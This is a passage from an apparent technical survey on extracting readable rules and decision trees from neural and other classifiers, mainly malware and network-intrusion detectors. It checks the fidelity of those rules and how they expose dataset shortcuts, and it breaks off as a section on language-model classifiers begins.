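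They tested the method on three medical datasets with a small network. Adding the second goal cut the average number of conditions in a rule set from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14, depending on the dataset and how much of it the network had trained on. Accuracy on ordinary patients changed by only −0.8 to +2.3 percentage points, so most of the extra conditions were not needed to classify those patients.

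The team also tested the networks and rules on patients with extreme measurements, whom they had left out of training. In one experiment on breast cancer data, the network classified every ordinary test case correctly but only 75.9% of the extreme ones. The short rule sets scored 94.7% and 92.5% on the extreme cases. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the rules seem to capture general principles where the network had fitted details.

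However, these rules describe the network less faithfully on extreme patients than on ordinary ones. The network was always right on ordinary patients, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity. On extreme patients, the rules' accuracy differs from the network's by 16.6 percentage points, so the rules must disagree with the network on at least that share of cases, and their fidelity is at most 83.4%. A person who read only the rules would not learn that the network does badly on extreme patients. Kodavanti and colleagues report no separate fidelity figures, although the evolution optimises fidelity.

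In another experiment, the team assumed that the network's training data was no longer available. They generated random inputs within the range of each feature, ran the network on them and evolved rules from its outputs. These rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary patients than rules evolved from real data. The team suggests that the network is unreliable in regions where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its behaviour there. An outside auditor of a malware detector would often lack the training data too. The loss of accuracy would probably be greater with thousands of related features, because random values would hardly ever resemble a real program.

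### Explaining a network or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making such decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* summarises one reason, which is that an explanation must be inaccurate, because otherwise nobody would need the opaque model. In a talk of the same title as the 2018 paper, Rudin (2020) added that interpretable models do not seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions, and that people who understand a model can find and correct its faults.

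An inaccurate explanation can still be useful in an audit. If a tree with 90% fidelity splits first on the "Rich" header, a researcher can change the training data to test whether the network relies on that header. Rudin's objection is much stronger when someone treats the rule as the reason for a particular verdict, for example when telling a software maker why a detector blocked a program. For some files the tree and the network disagree, so the tree cannot explain the network's verdict. Even when they agree, they may have used different features, because fidelity measures only whether their verdicts match.

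The Android experiments support Rudin's point about finding faults, since Liu and colleagues could see the age shortcut in Drebin's weights. But Drebin still learned the shortcut despite being interpretable, and although interpretability makes shortcuts easier to see, someone still has to recognise them.

The usual reply to Rudin is that simple models cannot handle complex data. In an early example, Craven and Shavlik's networks were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary decision trees. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), a decision tree reached 84.4% on the test task, while five networks reached 95.1% to 96.3%.

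But the rules extracted from those five networks reached 92.6% to 94%. TREPAN's trees also beat C4.5 on all four tasks. The extracted rules therefore kept much of the networks' advantage, which suggests that the ordinary methods had missed good rules. In such cases a developer could train a network, extract the rules and then use only the rules. That would meet Rudin's demand, provided the rules were short enough to read. Their fidelity to the network would also be irrelevant, because the network would no longer be in use.

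Whether an analyst can understand a rule extracted from a classifier of code depends on the model's input. A rule can mention the named features of the EMBER format, but a rule about the value of byte 40,212 would mean nothing to an analyst. To work from raw bytes, a simple model would first need software to turn them into meaningful features, and it could use only the features that the software's designers had thought to include.

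### Networks that are formulas

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to avoid the choice by training networks that are themselves logical formulas. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and defines its basic operations by simple arithmetic:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

If x is 0.8 and y is 0.7, then "x and y" is 0.5 and "x or y" is 1. When x and y are each either 0 or 1, the operations work as in ordinary logic.

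Leandro's neurons add up their weighted inputs and a constant, then cut off the result at 0 and 1. A neuron with two inputs, both with weight 1, computes "x and y" if the constant is −1 and "x or y" if it is 0. Weights of 0.9 and 1.2 would match neither operation, so training has to push every weight to −1, 0 or 1, a process Leandro calls crystallization. If every neuron then matches a logical operation, the extracted formula always gives the same output as the network, a fidelity of 100%.

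Leandro ran three training methods ten times each on six datasets. Two of the methods always produced whole-number weights, but their neurons generally did not match a single operation, so a further step had to find the closest formula. The third method produced whole-number weights in every run on one dataset and in no run on another.

The only formula Leandro identifies as exact throughout is "not (body shape or jacket colour)", from MONK-3, a small artificial benchmark. It classified 97.2% of test cases correctly, although the same training method averaged 71.4% over ten runs. The published formula leaves out the specific body shape and colour, so a reader would have to look up the inputs to apply it.

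A formula for diagnosing heart disease from five measurements looks more useful. Leandro reports that it was right on 85.0% of test patients. But the method that produced it has a listed average accuracy of 60.0% over ten runs, with no variation between them, so none of those runs could have reached 85.0%. Either the formula came from another run or one of the figures is wrong.

On a mushroom dataset with 111 inputs, all three methods averaged between 66% and 67%. The method that produced the exact MONK-3 formula needed an approximation to handle that many inputs, and the EMBER format has 2,568. Leandro considers the method impractical for very large networks.

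## Decision trees extracted from malware and network classifiers

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced TRUSTEE, a pedagogical method meant to reveal shortcuts in security classifiers. Like TREPAN, it fits a decision tree to a model's outputs. They argue that TREPAN's size limit can leave out important rules, so TRUSTEE grows the tree without a limit and prunes it afterwards.

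TRUSTEE also learns only from real examples. This avoids the impossible files that TREPAN can generate, but the resulting tree describes the model's behavior only on data like those examples.

### How TRUSTEE builds a tree

The user supplies a trained model and a dataset, usually the model's training data. Jacobs and colleagues recommend the starting values below.

1. Run the model on every example and replace the labels with its answers.
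2. Draw a random 30% of the examples and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Grow a tree on the training part.
4. Find the test examples on which the tree and the model disagree, and add copies of them to the dataset with the model's answers. Later samples will then contain more of these difficult cases.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
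6. Prune this tree to the ten branches that classify the most examples.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are ten pruned trees, and choose the one that agrees most with the others.

Agreement is the share of examples on which two trees give the same answer. Suppose trees A and B agree on 96% of examples, A and C on 92%, and B and C on 90%. The average agreement is 94% for A, 93% for B and 91% for C, so TRUSTEE would choose A. Choosing the tree with the highest average guards against using one distorted by an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran one case study 50 times without the last step, most trees agreed closely with the rest, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%.

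Agreement compares only the answers, however, so trees that agree closely may still point to different shortcuts.

Pruning, like TREPAN's size limit, can hide a shortcut that affects only a few files, although Jacobs and colleagues argue that rarely used branches mostly reflect details of the training data and can be ignored.

TRUSTEE presents the pruned tree in a "trust report", together with the results of some further analyses. An expert can use it to look for three warning signs:

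- **A few features classify most of the examples.** The model may have taken a shortcut, although the task may also simply be easy.
- **Accuracy hardly falls when the software removes the most important features and retrains the model.** Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a strong sign of spurious correlations. Related core features could have the same effect, since a program that records keystrokes, for example, may call several functions that give it away.
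- **An important feature has unrealistic values.** This can happen if all the data came from one small test network.

None of these signs proves that a classifier has learned a shortcut. An expert still has to judge whether a feature makes sense, then test the suspicion by changing the data.

### A VPN detector and the format of its recordings

One case study examined a 2017 convolutional network that distinguishes VPN traffic, which is encrypted and sent through an intermediary, from ordinary traffic. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its designers reported precision and recall of nearly 100%. TRUSTEE extracted a tree with only three questions and seven nodes. The tree's output matched the network's on every test case, a fidelity of 1.00.

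All three questions were about bytes near the start of the recording, before any of the encrypted content. These bytes differed between the classes because, in this dataset, recordings of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the sender and receiver, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The missing header shifted all the later bytes, so the same position held different information in the two classes. The byte in the tree's first question was a protocol code of 6 or 17 in most VPN recordings, but in ordinary ones it was part of a hardware address and usually a larger number.

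Jacobs and colleagues tested this explanation by altering bytes in the test recordings and running the network again. If the network had followed the tree, changing the three bytes would have made it misclassify every VPN recording.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three in the tree | 0.955 |
| A block of 32 that includes those three | 0.856 |
| The first 64 | 0.734 |
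| The first 128 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference, so the tree had misidentified the bytes the network needed, even though it matched the network perfectly. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023), in slides for a talk also called *AI/ML for Network Security*, point to another byte the network could have used, which records the file's format. This byte was 1 in ordinary recordings and 101 in VPN recordings without an Ethernet header.

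The larger alterations support the broader suspicion that the network relied on headers. The fall to 0.734 is the best evidence, because the first 64 bytes are almost entirely headers. The last row is harder to interpret because the headers take up only about 80 bytes, so the alteration also changed some of the traffic itself.

### Heartbleed attacks with open connections

Another case study used a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of harmless network traffic and 13 kinds of attack, including one that exploits Heartbleed, a flaw that made servers return parts of their memory. The dataset describes each connection by 78 features, such as its duration, and several published classifiers had average precision and recall above 99% on it. But the test data contained only three Heartbleed connections. Jacobs and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer classes in the training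 data to give every class the same weight.

The full tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, but pruning it to three branches left six nodes. The first split separated the Heartbleed attacks from everything else by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When the team removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The recordings showed that whoever generated the attacks had kept the connection open between messages, which made the total time very long.

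Large packets are arguably a core feature, because the attack works by obtaining an oversized reply, but the long time is an artifact of how the attacks were run. To test whether the forest would recognise Heartbleed without the long time, Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each reply, and the forest recognised none of them.

This failure discredits the forest and is also evidence that the small tree describes the forest poorly. The largest packets in the new attacks were about as big as before, so the tree's first split would still have classified the attacks as Heartbleed. The tree and the forest must therefore have disagreed on nearly all 1,000 attacks. In the original data, large packets and long times always occurred together, so a fidelity score could not show which of them the forest used.

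The slides list a fidelity of 0.99 beside the six-node tree, but this figure probably belongs to the full tree. The balanced data had 14 classes of equal size. The small tree identifies three of them and leaves the other 79% of examples in one group. If it assigned that whole group to a single class, it could match an accurate classifier on only about 4 in 14 examples, or 29%. The slides also show 0.99 beside a five-node tree for another detector, Kitsune, but the 2022 paper reports a fidelity of 0.94 for that tree and 0.99 for the full one.

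### Lower fidelity in a second study

Kumar and Thing (2024), who compared explanations of neural intrusion detectors, applied TRUSTEE to Kitsune and three others. Kitsune outputs a score for how unusual the traffic is instead of a class, so fidelity here means R-squared. A value of 1 means that the tree predicts the detector's scores perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting their average. A negative value means that it does worse. These are the results on recordings of Mirai, malware that infects household devices:

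| Detector | Nodes, full tree | Fidelity, full tree | Nodes, pruned tree | Fidelity, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 133,377 | 0.786 | 37 | 0.721 |
| ENIDrift | 5 | 0.715 | 1 | 0 |
| HELAD | 26,289 | 0 | 435 | 0 |
| HorusEye | 45 | −1.365 | 1 | 0 |

Kumar and Thing's tree for Kitsune had 133,377 nodes but matched the detector's decisions less closely than the five-node tree in the earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues. Jacobs and colleagues sampled equal numbers of harmless and malicious packets, while Kumar and Thing drew from the whole dataset, which is mostly attack traffic. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap, but a fidelity figure describes how well a tree matches a model on a particular sample.

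Some of the zeros may come from the software. ENIDrift's full tree had only three branches, so pruning it to the ten largest should have changed nothing, but only one node remained. The documentation for Trustee, the program that implements the method, lists a second pruning rule based on how mixed the examples in a branch are. That rule may have removed the branches.

Kumar and Thing also compared the trees with SHAP. For several groups of examples, they calculated the share of features in the relevant branch that SHAP also ranked highly. The average was 0.38 for HorusEye and 0 for ENIDrift. They report 0.17 for Kitsune, but the three scores they list for it (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37. Agreement was highest for HorusEye, although its tree had negative fidelity, so two explanation methods can pick the same features even when one describes the model very badly.

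### Six mixes of packed and unpacked programs

*Beyond the Wrapper* applied TRUSTEE to malware detectors to find out whether they learn what programs do or only traces of how someone built and packed them. The team made six mixes of 8,792 files from the collection that Aghakhani and colleagues had assembled for their packing experiments. Half of each mix was packed malware and the other half was harmless files. The share of harmless files that were packed rose from 0% in the first mix to 100% in the last, in steps of 20 percentage points.

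The main detector was TabNet, a neural network for tables of features that selects a few features at each step. For each mix, the team trained TabNet five times on different samples and extracted a tree each time. Its accuracy was above 90%. They then located the most important features in the files and, with the help of security experts, judged whether each was related to the program's behaviour.

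The leading feature changed with the mix. The table gives an example from one run in each of three mixes, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Harmless files that were packed | Leading feature in the tree | Harmless files with it | Malicious files with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Compiler's byte pattern | 69% | 8% |
| 40% | Certificate data | 63% | 4% |
| 80% | Certificate data | 68% | 5% |

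The compiler's pattern ranked first in four of the five runs on the first mix. It is four bytes that spell "QQSV" when read as text. In the code section of an unpacked program, these bytes are instructions that save values for later use, and the team traced them to Microsoft's build tools. Packing hides the code, so the pattern was rare in the packed malware. A tree could therefore separate the classes by whether ordinary compiled code was visible.

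This pattern became less useful when some of the harmless files were packed too. The most important features were then mostly fragments of certificate data from the digital signatures at the end of files, and this remained true when every file was packed. The signatures probably remained useful because publishers sign a program after packing it, which leaves the signature readable. Other important features included pieces of text, such as web addresses and the names of system functions.

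The team repeated the experiment with XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees, and found much the same change from compiler bytes to certificate data. They conclude that 85% to 90% of the features TRUSTEE marked as important were unrelated to malicious behaviour, and that the cause is the data, not the choice of model.

At least part of the comparison is unreliable. For the first mix, the table lists the same leading features and the same importance scores, to three decimal places, for XGBoost's five runs as for TabNet's. Two such different models are unlikely to produce the same five scores, so the table probably repeats TabNet's results by mistake.

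### Do the trees describe the detectors?

The collection had no unpacked malware, so every unpacked file in the first five mixes was harmless. More importantly, a static detector could not read most of the malicious instructions, so the experiment's design partly explains why the important features included almost no malicious behaviour. The experiment cannot show what the same detectors would learn from malware with readable code.

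The results also describe the extracted trees and only indirectly the detectors, because TRUSTEE ranks features by their role in the tree. If several features carry the same information, the tree may use only one of them even if the detector uses them all. This probably happened with the certificates, since the trees from different runs used different fragments of the same kind of data.

*Beyond the Wrapper* reports neither the size of the trees nor their fidelity, which determines how far the findings apply to the detectors, although the Trustee software returns a fidelity figure with every tree. The leading feature alone cannot explain the detectors' accuracy. In the mix with 40% of harmless files packed, a rule that called a file harmless if it contained the certificate fragment, and malicious otherwise, would be right on about 80% of files, while the detectors were right on more than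 90%.

The team did not run the simple check of deleting the certificate data and retraining, so it is unclear how much accuracy the detectors would have lost. The evidence for packing itself is stronger and comes from retraining experiments that Aghakhani and colleagues ran on the same collection.

The five runs on each mix are also less independent than they appear. The collection has only 4,396 unpacked harmless files, and the first mix uses all of them, so every run on that mix had the same ones. The runs' agreement on the compiler's pattern partly reflects this overlap.

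The figure of 85% to 90% for artifacts is hard to verify. The published tables for three of the mixes list the top three features in each TabNet run, 45 in all. Thirteen of these, or 29%, are sequences of machine instructions, which the team counts as signs of behaviour. The 85% to 90% figure covers all features with any importance, including many outside these tables, so the two results are compatible. But features near the top of a tree matter most, and artifacts made up at most 71% of the top features listed.

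The classification is also debatable. "QQSV" represents four instructions that store values, and the team calls it a compiler artifact. But a sequence of a jump, a move and two store instructions counts as behaviour in the tables. Neither sequence is evidence of harm, and both were more common in harmless files than in malware.

Certificate data raises a different problem, because a feature can be unrelated to behaviour without being spurious. A signature is evidence of a program's origin, and whether a detector should use it depends on the deployment. In these mixes, certificate fragments were more than ten times as common in harmless files as in malicious ones. The feature would also help a detector in deployment if a similar difference held there. The team could have checked whether the difference persists by testing the detectors on files from another source or period, but did not. A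 byte fragment is also weaker evidence than a verified signature, since it shows only that a file contains certificate data, not that the signature is valid.

The last experiment used XGBoost on the original EMBER dataset. The results list three runs, each with a different leading feature:

| Run | Leading feature | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A measure of local randomness | 1.00 |
| 2 | Import of `GetDC`, a Windows function used for drawing on the screen | 1.00 |
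| 3 | Web addresses in the file | 0.77 |

The team's inference that the detector relied almost entirely on one feature at a time is unlikely to be correct. An importance of 1.00 means that the extracted tree used no other feature, but the detector combined 500 trees and had an accuracy above 95%. Knowing whether a program imports a drawing function could hardly be enough to reproduce the detector's verdicts. If one feature did determine them, it would also be strange for that feature to change completely between runs.

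A better explanation may be that the trees were too small to describe the detector, and each used a different feature from many that were about equally useful. Fidelity figures would have shown whether this is correct. Without them, the EMBER result is better evidence that the explanations were unstable than that the detector depended on a single feature.

### Why finding no shortcut does not clear a model

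Jacobs and colleagues state that researchers can use TRUSTEE to find shortcuts in a model, but not to show that it has none. One confirmed shortcut is enough to show that the model's test score is not good evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. To show that there are none, a researcher would have to rule out every possible shortcut, which Jacobs and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

Another of their case studies shows how many shortcuts a dataset can contain. An intrusion detector built by automated software read 4,480 individual bits from packet headers and had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. The extracted tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. In this dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter helped distinguish the two.

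The team removed this field and other prominent ones step by step, retraining the detector each time. When only the optional settings in the TCP header remained, its F1 was still 0.990. Unchanged accuracy after removing the time-to-live shortcut would therefore not have been enough to show that the detector was sound. On traffic from the team's own campus, the original detector's average F1 was only 0.28, and it recognized none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. This test shows that the detector did not generalize, but it does not identify which shortcut was responsible, because the campus traffic differed from the training data in many ways.

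*Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar effect remained in classifiers of encrypted traffic after known shortcuts were removed. The study varied the overlap in source addresses between the training and test data. Accuracy was 32 to 33 percentage points higher with complete overlap than with none. When fields that identify the computers involved were masked, the difference was still about 8 points. The classifiers may have recognised familiar computers by other fields, or those computers may have produced similar traffic in both sets.

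A researcher can also search for suspicious fields without a surrogate. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) ranks packet fields by how much information they share with the label. For malware traffic, the highest-ranked fields included the recipient's hardware address, which has no bearing on whether traffic is malicious. Like other dataset audits, this ranking cannot show whether a particular model uses these fields as shortcuts. It can also miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of fields, because it scores each field separately.

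A confirmed shortcut discredits a model only for the task and data in question. Jacobs and colleagues found that Kitsune's scores on the Mirai recordings depended mainly on the volume of traffic, but they add that it might still detect other attacks if trained on representative data. Researchers also have to confirm the shortcut with a separate test, because a tree can indicate the wrong feature, as it did for the VPN detector.

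*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a system for using decision trees to improve a dataset in rounds. Researchers train a model, look for shortcuts with a tool such as TRUSTEE, and collect new data to remove any they find. The paper's standard for a good dataset is that a model trained on it is "not obviously prone to inductive biases and, therefore, likely to generalize". That inference is too strong, because a shortcut may not appear in the extracted tree, or an expert may fail to recognise it. Each round can remove a known shortcut, but researchers still need to test the model on data from other networks to see whether it generalizes to them.

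## Malware detectors built to state their own rules

A rule extracted from a trained network can classify some inputs differently from the network, as several of TRUSTEE's trees did. Some researchers try to avoid this by making rules part of the detector. They either design a network so that software can extract a logical formula from it, or classify files with rules alone.

### What analysts want from a rule

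Saad, Briguglio and Elmiligi (2019), in *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection*, argue that security analysts prefer rules because they have to adjust a detector to control its errors. Every detector flags some harmless programs. An analyst who can read the rule responsible can narrow it, and may notice that it is too broad or overfits the training files. This is a position paper without data on analysts, but Smith, Ingram and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Analysis of Executables to Detect and Characterize Malware*, note that false alarms often overwhelm analysts, who have to investigate many of them by hand.

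Analysts can also test rules one at a time. *Trident* (2026) used a language model to write 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples and kept only those that met its quality criteria. Checking a rule against labelled files shows how often it is wrong, although files from the same source may share the rule's bias.

Some rules can serve as signatures, the patterns that security software searches for. *AutoPYara* (2026) generates them for YARA, a common tool for such searches. One of its rules requires five short byte sequences that occur in nearly all of the 613 files in a cluster of related malware. Software can apply this rule directly, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the bytes about what the malware does. Saad and colleagues therefore want rules that describe a program's behaviour instead of a model's features.

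A readable rule shown next to a verdict may not be the reason for it. In *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a neural network classifies the file while a separate set of handwritten rules describes what the file might do. The rules may help an analyst understand the file, but they do not affect the network's verdict, so they cannot explain it.

### How a Logic Explained Network selects inputs

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes networks whose inputs are statements a person can understand, such as "the file has a digital signature", each with a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). After training, software derives a logical formula from the network's outputs. Training encourages the network to rely on only a few inputs, because a formula with hundreds of inputs would be unreadable.

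In one version, by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, the inputs compete with each other:

1. For each input, add up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the next layer. This gives a raw score, γ.
2. Convert the raw scores to relevance scores between 0 and 1, so that the input with the highest raw score gets 1.
3. Multiply each input by its relevance, so that unimportant inputs have little effect on the network.
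4. Leave inputs with a relevance below 0.5 out of the formula.

The second step is equivalent to

relevance of input j = exp((γⱼ − highest γ) / τ)

where τ is a setting called the temperature. If three inputs have raw scores of 3, 2.5 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives relevances of 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and the formula can use the first two inputs. A temperature of 0.5 gives 1, 0.37 and 0.02, which leaves only the first.

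Training minimises the network's prediction error plus a penalty for spreading relevance across many inputs. The penalty is the entropy of the relevance scores, rescaled to add up to 1. It is zero when one input has all the relevance and highest when all inputs have the same amount. Researchers can increase the weight of the penalty to get shorter formulas.

This penalty makes explanations simpler but does not protect against shortcuts. If a single artifact predicts the training labels almost perfectly, a network that uses only that artifact has both a low error and a low penalty, while a network that combines several core features would have a higher penalty.

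### From answers to a formula

To extract the formula, software runs the trained network on many files and records the selected inputs as true or false, next to the network's verdict. In an invented example with three selected inputs, the record might look like this:

| Section with nearly random bytes | Signature | Debugging information | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Malicious |
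| Yes | No | No | Malicious |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmless |
| No | No | Yes | Harmless |

The software turns each "malicious" row into a list of conditions joined by "and", then joins these lists with "or". The two lists here differ only in whether the file has debugging information. That condition makes no difference, so the formula simplifies to "a section with nearly random bytes and no signature". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm is a standard way to make such simplifications without changing what the formula means.

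Exact simplification is often not enough. With 25 yes-or-no inputs there are more than 33 million possible combinations, and a large collection may contain thousands of them. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Logically Explainable Malware Detection*, compared three ways of choosing which lists of conditions to keep:

- The **raw** formula joins the lists that occur most often in the training data.
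- The **standard** formula includes a list only if it improves accuracy on a separate set of files. Anthony and colleagues found that this tends to favour lists that catch a lot of malware but also raise many false alarms.
- The **tailored** formula, their own version, also requires each list to reach a minimum precision, and software searches for the best minimum. It also drops conditions that come from unusual files.

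### Accurate networks and short formulas

Anthony and colleagues trained their networks on 600,000 files from EMBER and tested them on another 200,000. The collection as a whole had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. They converted the data to yes-or-no features. The table compares their results with those of the most accurate opaque model they list, which come from an earlier paper. It also includes a decision tree that Homola, Anthony and colleagues trained on similar features in *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*.

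| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Explained Network, 10 features | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| Logic Explained Network, 100 features | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| Logic Explained Network, 1,000 features | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| Logic Explained Network, all features | 87.0% | 11.8% |
| Opaque neural network | 95% | 4.8% |
| Decision tree, 200 features | 91.6% | 9.1% |

The best Logic Explained Network scores within three percentage points of the opaque network, but less than one point above the decision tree. It had a larger advantage over concept learning, which searches directly for logical descriptions of a class. On samples of 5,000 files, concept learning was 62% to 72% accurate and the Logic Explained Network was 87% accurate. Homola and colleagues later raised concept learning's F1 above 90% by training it separately on each of five malware families. A false-positive rate of 6.5%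 is still far above the 0.1% that many detection tasks require.

These are the networks' accuracies, not those of the formulas. To evaluate the formulas, Anthony and colleagues used only 25,000 files and at most 25 features:

| Formula | Fidelity, 5 features | Fidelity, 15 features | Fidelity, 25 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Tailored | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Standard | 81% | 78% | 73% |

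The raw formula matches the network best, but it grew from 65 terms with five features to 42,175 terms with 25 features, too many for anyone to read. The two shortened versions had between 4 and 225 terms. Anthony and colleagues describe the tailored formulas as the less complex of the two, but their chart's legend suggests the opposite.

The tailored method clearly improves on the standard one, but with 25 features its formula still disagreed with the network on 16% of files. The networks needed about 100 features to reach 92% accuracy, and the team reports no fidelity or formula length for networks with that many features. The results therefore do not show that a short formula can closely match a detector that is 92% accurate. Homola and colleagues call the explanations from these networks "inherently faithful", but acknowledge that simplifying them can reduce fidelity.

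### Growing and pruning rules with RIPPER

RIPPER, which William Cohen introduced in 1995, learns if-then rules directly from labelled examples. The rules are the classifier, so there is no network for them to misrepresent. To describe a malware family, it works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a larger part for growing rules and a smaller part for pruning them.
2. Start with an empty rule and add the condition that best separates the family from other files. Continue until the rule matches no other files in the growing part.
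3. Remove conditions from the end of the rule if this improves its score on the pruning part.
4. Set aside the examples that the rule matches and grow another rule for the rest. Stop when further rules would add more complexity than they are worth.
5. Go back over the rules and try to replace each with a better one.

The pruning score is (p − n) / (p + n), where p is the number of family members that the rule matches and n is the number of other files it matches. Suppose a rule with three conditions matches 40 family members and 10 other files, for a score of 0.6. If the rule without its last condition matches 70 family members and still 10 other files, the score rises to 0.75 and RIPPER drops the condition. Pruning on separate examples removes conditions that only fit peculiarities of the growing part, but conditions that rely on an artifact found throughout the collection will survive,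 because the artifact is equally useful in both parts.

### Comparing rules as malware changes

In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) used RIPPER to find out whether a malware family had changed. They took between 1,026 and 8,418 samples from each of six families. To simulate evolution, they generated altered versions of the samples with software and kept those that a classifier trained on EMBER no longer detected.

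They divided each original family into two random halves and ran RIPPER on each half, then on the altered versions. They measured the distance between two rule sets by applying both to the same files:

distance = files on which the rule sets disagree / all files

Two halves of an unchanged family should produce similar rules, so a much larger distance suggests that the family has changed. For Mokes, a program that installs other malware, the distance to the altered versions was up to 15 times the distance between the halves. Jurečková and Jureček set the threshold for detecting a change halfway between the average distance within the original family and the average distance to the altered one.

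They repeated the test ten times for each family at each of eight feature counts, from 3 to 100. The method was right in 442 of 480 tests, or 92.08%. It made no errors on Mokes or on Agensla, a password stealer, but was wrong in 22.5% of tests on DCRat, which gives attackers remote control of a computer. Using more features did not consistently improve accuracy.

This result would probably be worse in practice, because the researchers calculated the threshold from the average distance to the altered samples, which an analyst waiting for a family to change would not have yet. All the changes also came from one generator, so the rules may detect traces of that generator rather than the changes malware authors make over time.

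The study offers little evidence that the rules explain what changed. Because the distance compares only verdicts, it can be zero for two rule sets that have no features in common. An analyst would have to read both sets to find the changes, and the paper prints no such pair. Its one example of a rule set, for Agensla, labels the features f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the paper doesn't define them. Every rule requires f₃ to equal 72, and the first rule is redundant because a later one covers the same files with fewer conditions.

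The choice of harmless files may also have introduced a shortcut. RIPPER needs harmless files for comparison, and the researchers took them from EMBER, while the malware came from the RawMal-TF collection. Some conditions in the rules might therefore distinguish the two collections instead of describing the malware family.

### A readable rule can still be a shortcut

Ciravegna and colleagues give an example of how a formula can expose biased data. If a network trained on photographs produces the rule "snow and trees mean wolf", a reader can see that it has learned the background and reject the rule, because they know that snow is not part of a wolf.

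Malware rules are harder to judge. Homola and colleagues publish a rule from a Logic Explained Network. It classifies a file as malicious if the file has no digital signature and contains a section of nearly random bytes. (The printed formula leaves out the "no", but the text describes the rule as indicating "packed or unsigned malware".) The rule doesn't mention anything the program does. Nearly random bytes are typical of packing, and signatures were prominent among the artifacts that TRUSTEE found.

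Homola and colleagues report that experts validated this rule. The experts had some reason to, because malware is often packed and unsigned. Whether the rule is a shortcut depends on where the detector is used. But their approval shows that a plausible artifact can pass expert review, even in the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends.

Even so, an analyst can tell from the rule which harmless programs it will flag, namely packed ones from developers who do not sign their software. An opaque verdict does not provide this information. Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in up to half of harmless files, so this group is worth checking before using the rule. The analyst could also delete the rule and measure how much malware the remaining rules miss.

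The choice of features limits which shortcuts a rule can contain. For example, Homola and colleagues left out counts of byte values because people cannot interpret them, so no rule can depend directly on those counts. The remaining features can still be spurious. In *Rule Extraction and Interaction-Aware Explainability for AI-Driven Malware Detection*, Anthony, Galadima and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from an ordinary neural network trained on yes-or-no features from EMBER. They found that the network often relied on structural anomalies in files rather than behaviour typical of known malware. The rules had an F1 of 83%, so they classified files fairly well without describing much malicious behaviour.

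No formal study appears to have examined how well analysts can judge such rules. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues had one cybersecurity expert assess how practical their rules were. Homola and colleagues collected informal feedback from malware experts, who found many rules "rather simple" and less insightful than they had hoped, but valued rules with graded terms, such as "very few imported functions". Homola and colleagues call for more rigorous studies.

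Work on other readable detectors has the same gap. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026) uses case studies to demonstrate that another rule-based classifier is readable, and leaves user studies for later. *MARS* (2026), a system that applies explicit rules to a language model's findings, has not been compared with expert judgement either.

*SoK* (2022) reports an interview in which a security expert with more than ten years of experience reviewed feature rankings for a PDF malware detector. The expert found some of the features interesting, including "author_dot", because they had not previously considered it a sign of malware. The feature might have been a real sign of malware or an artifact of the dataset, and the expert could not have determined which from the ranking alone. This suggests that a formal study would need to test whether experts can tell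 the two apart.

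## Rules drawn from language-model classifiers

The rules in the last two sections use features that already have names, such as a missing digital signature. A classifier built on a language model turns text into thousands of unnamed numbers at every layer, so a researcher who wants a readable rule must first identify features that the rule can refer to. The three main studies below, all from 2026, used ordinary text or chatbot prompts, so their findings are untested on classifiers of code. Work on code has not yet filled this gap. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, sort a code model's internal states into named groups but extract no decision rules. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) examines whether a tool also used in the third study helps find bugs.

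### Internal states read as words

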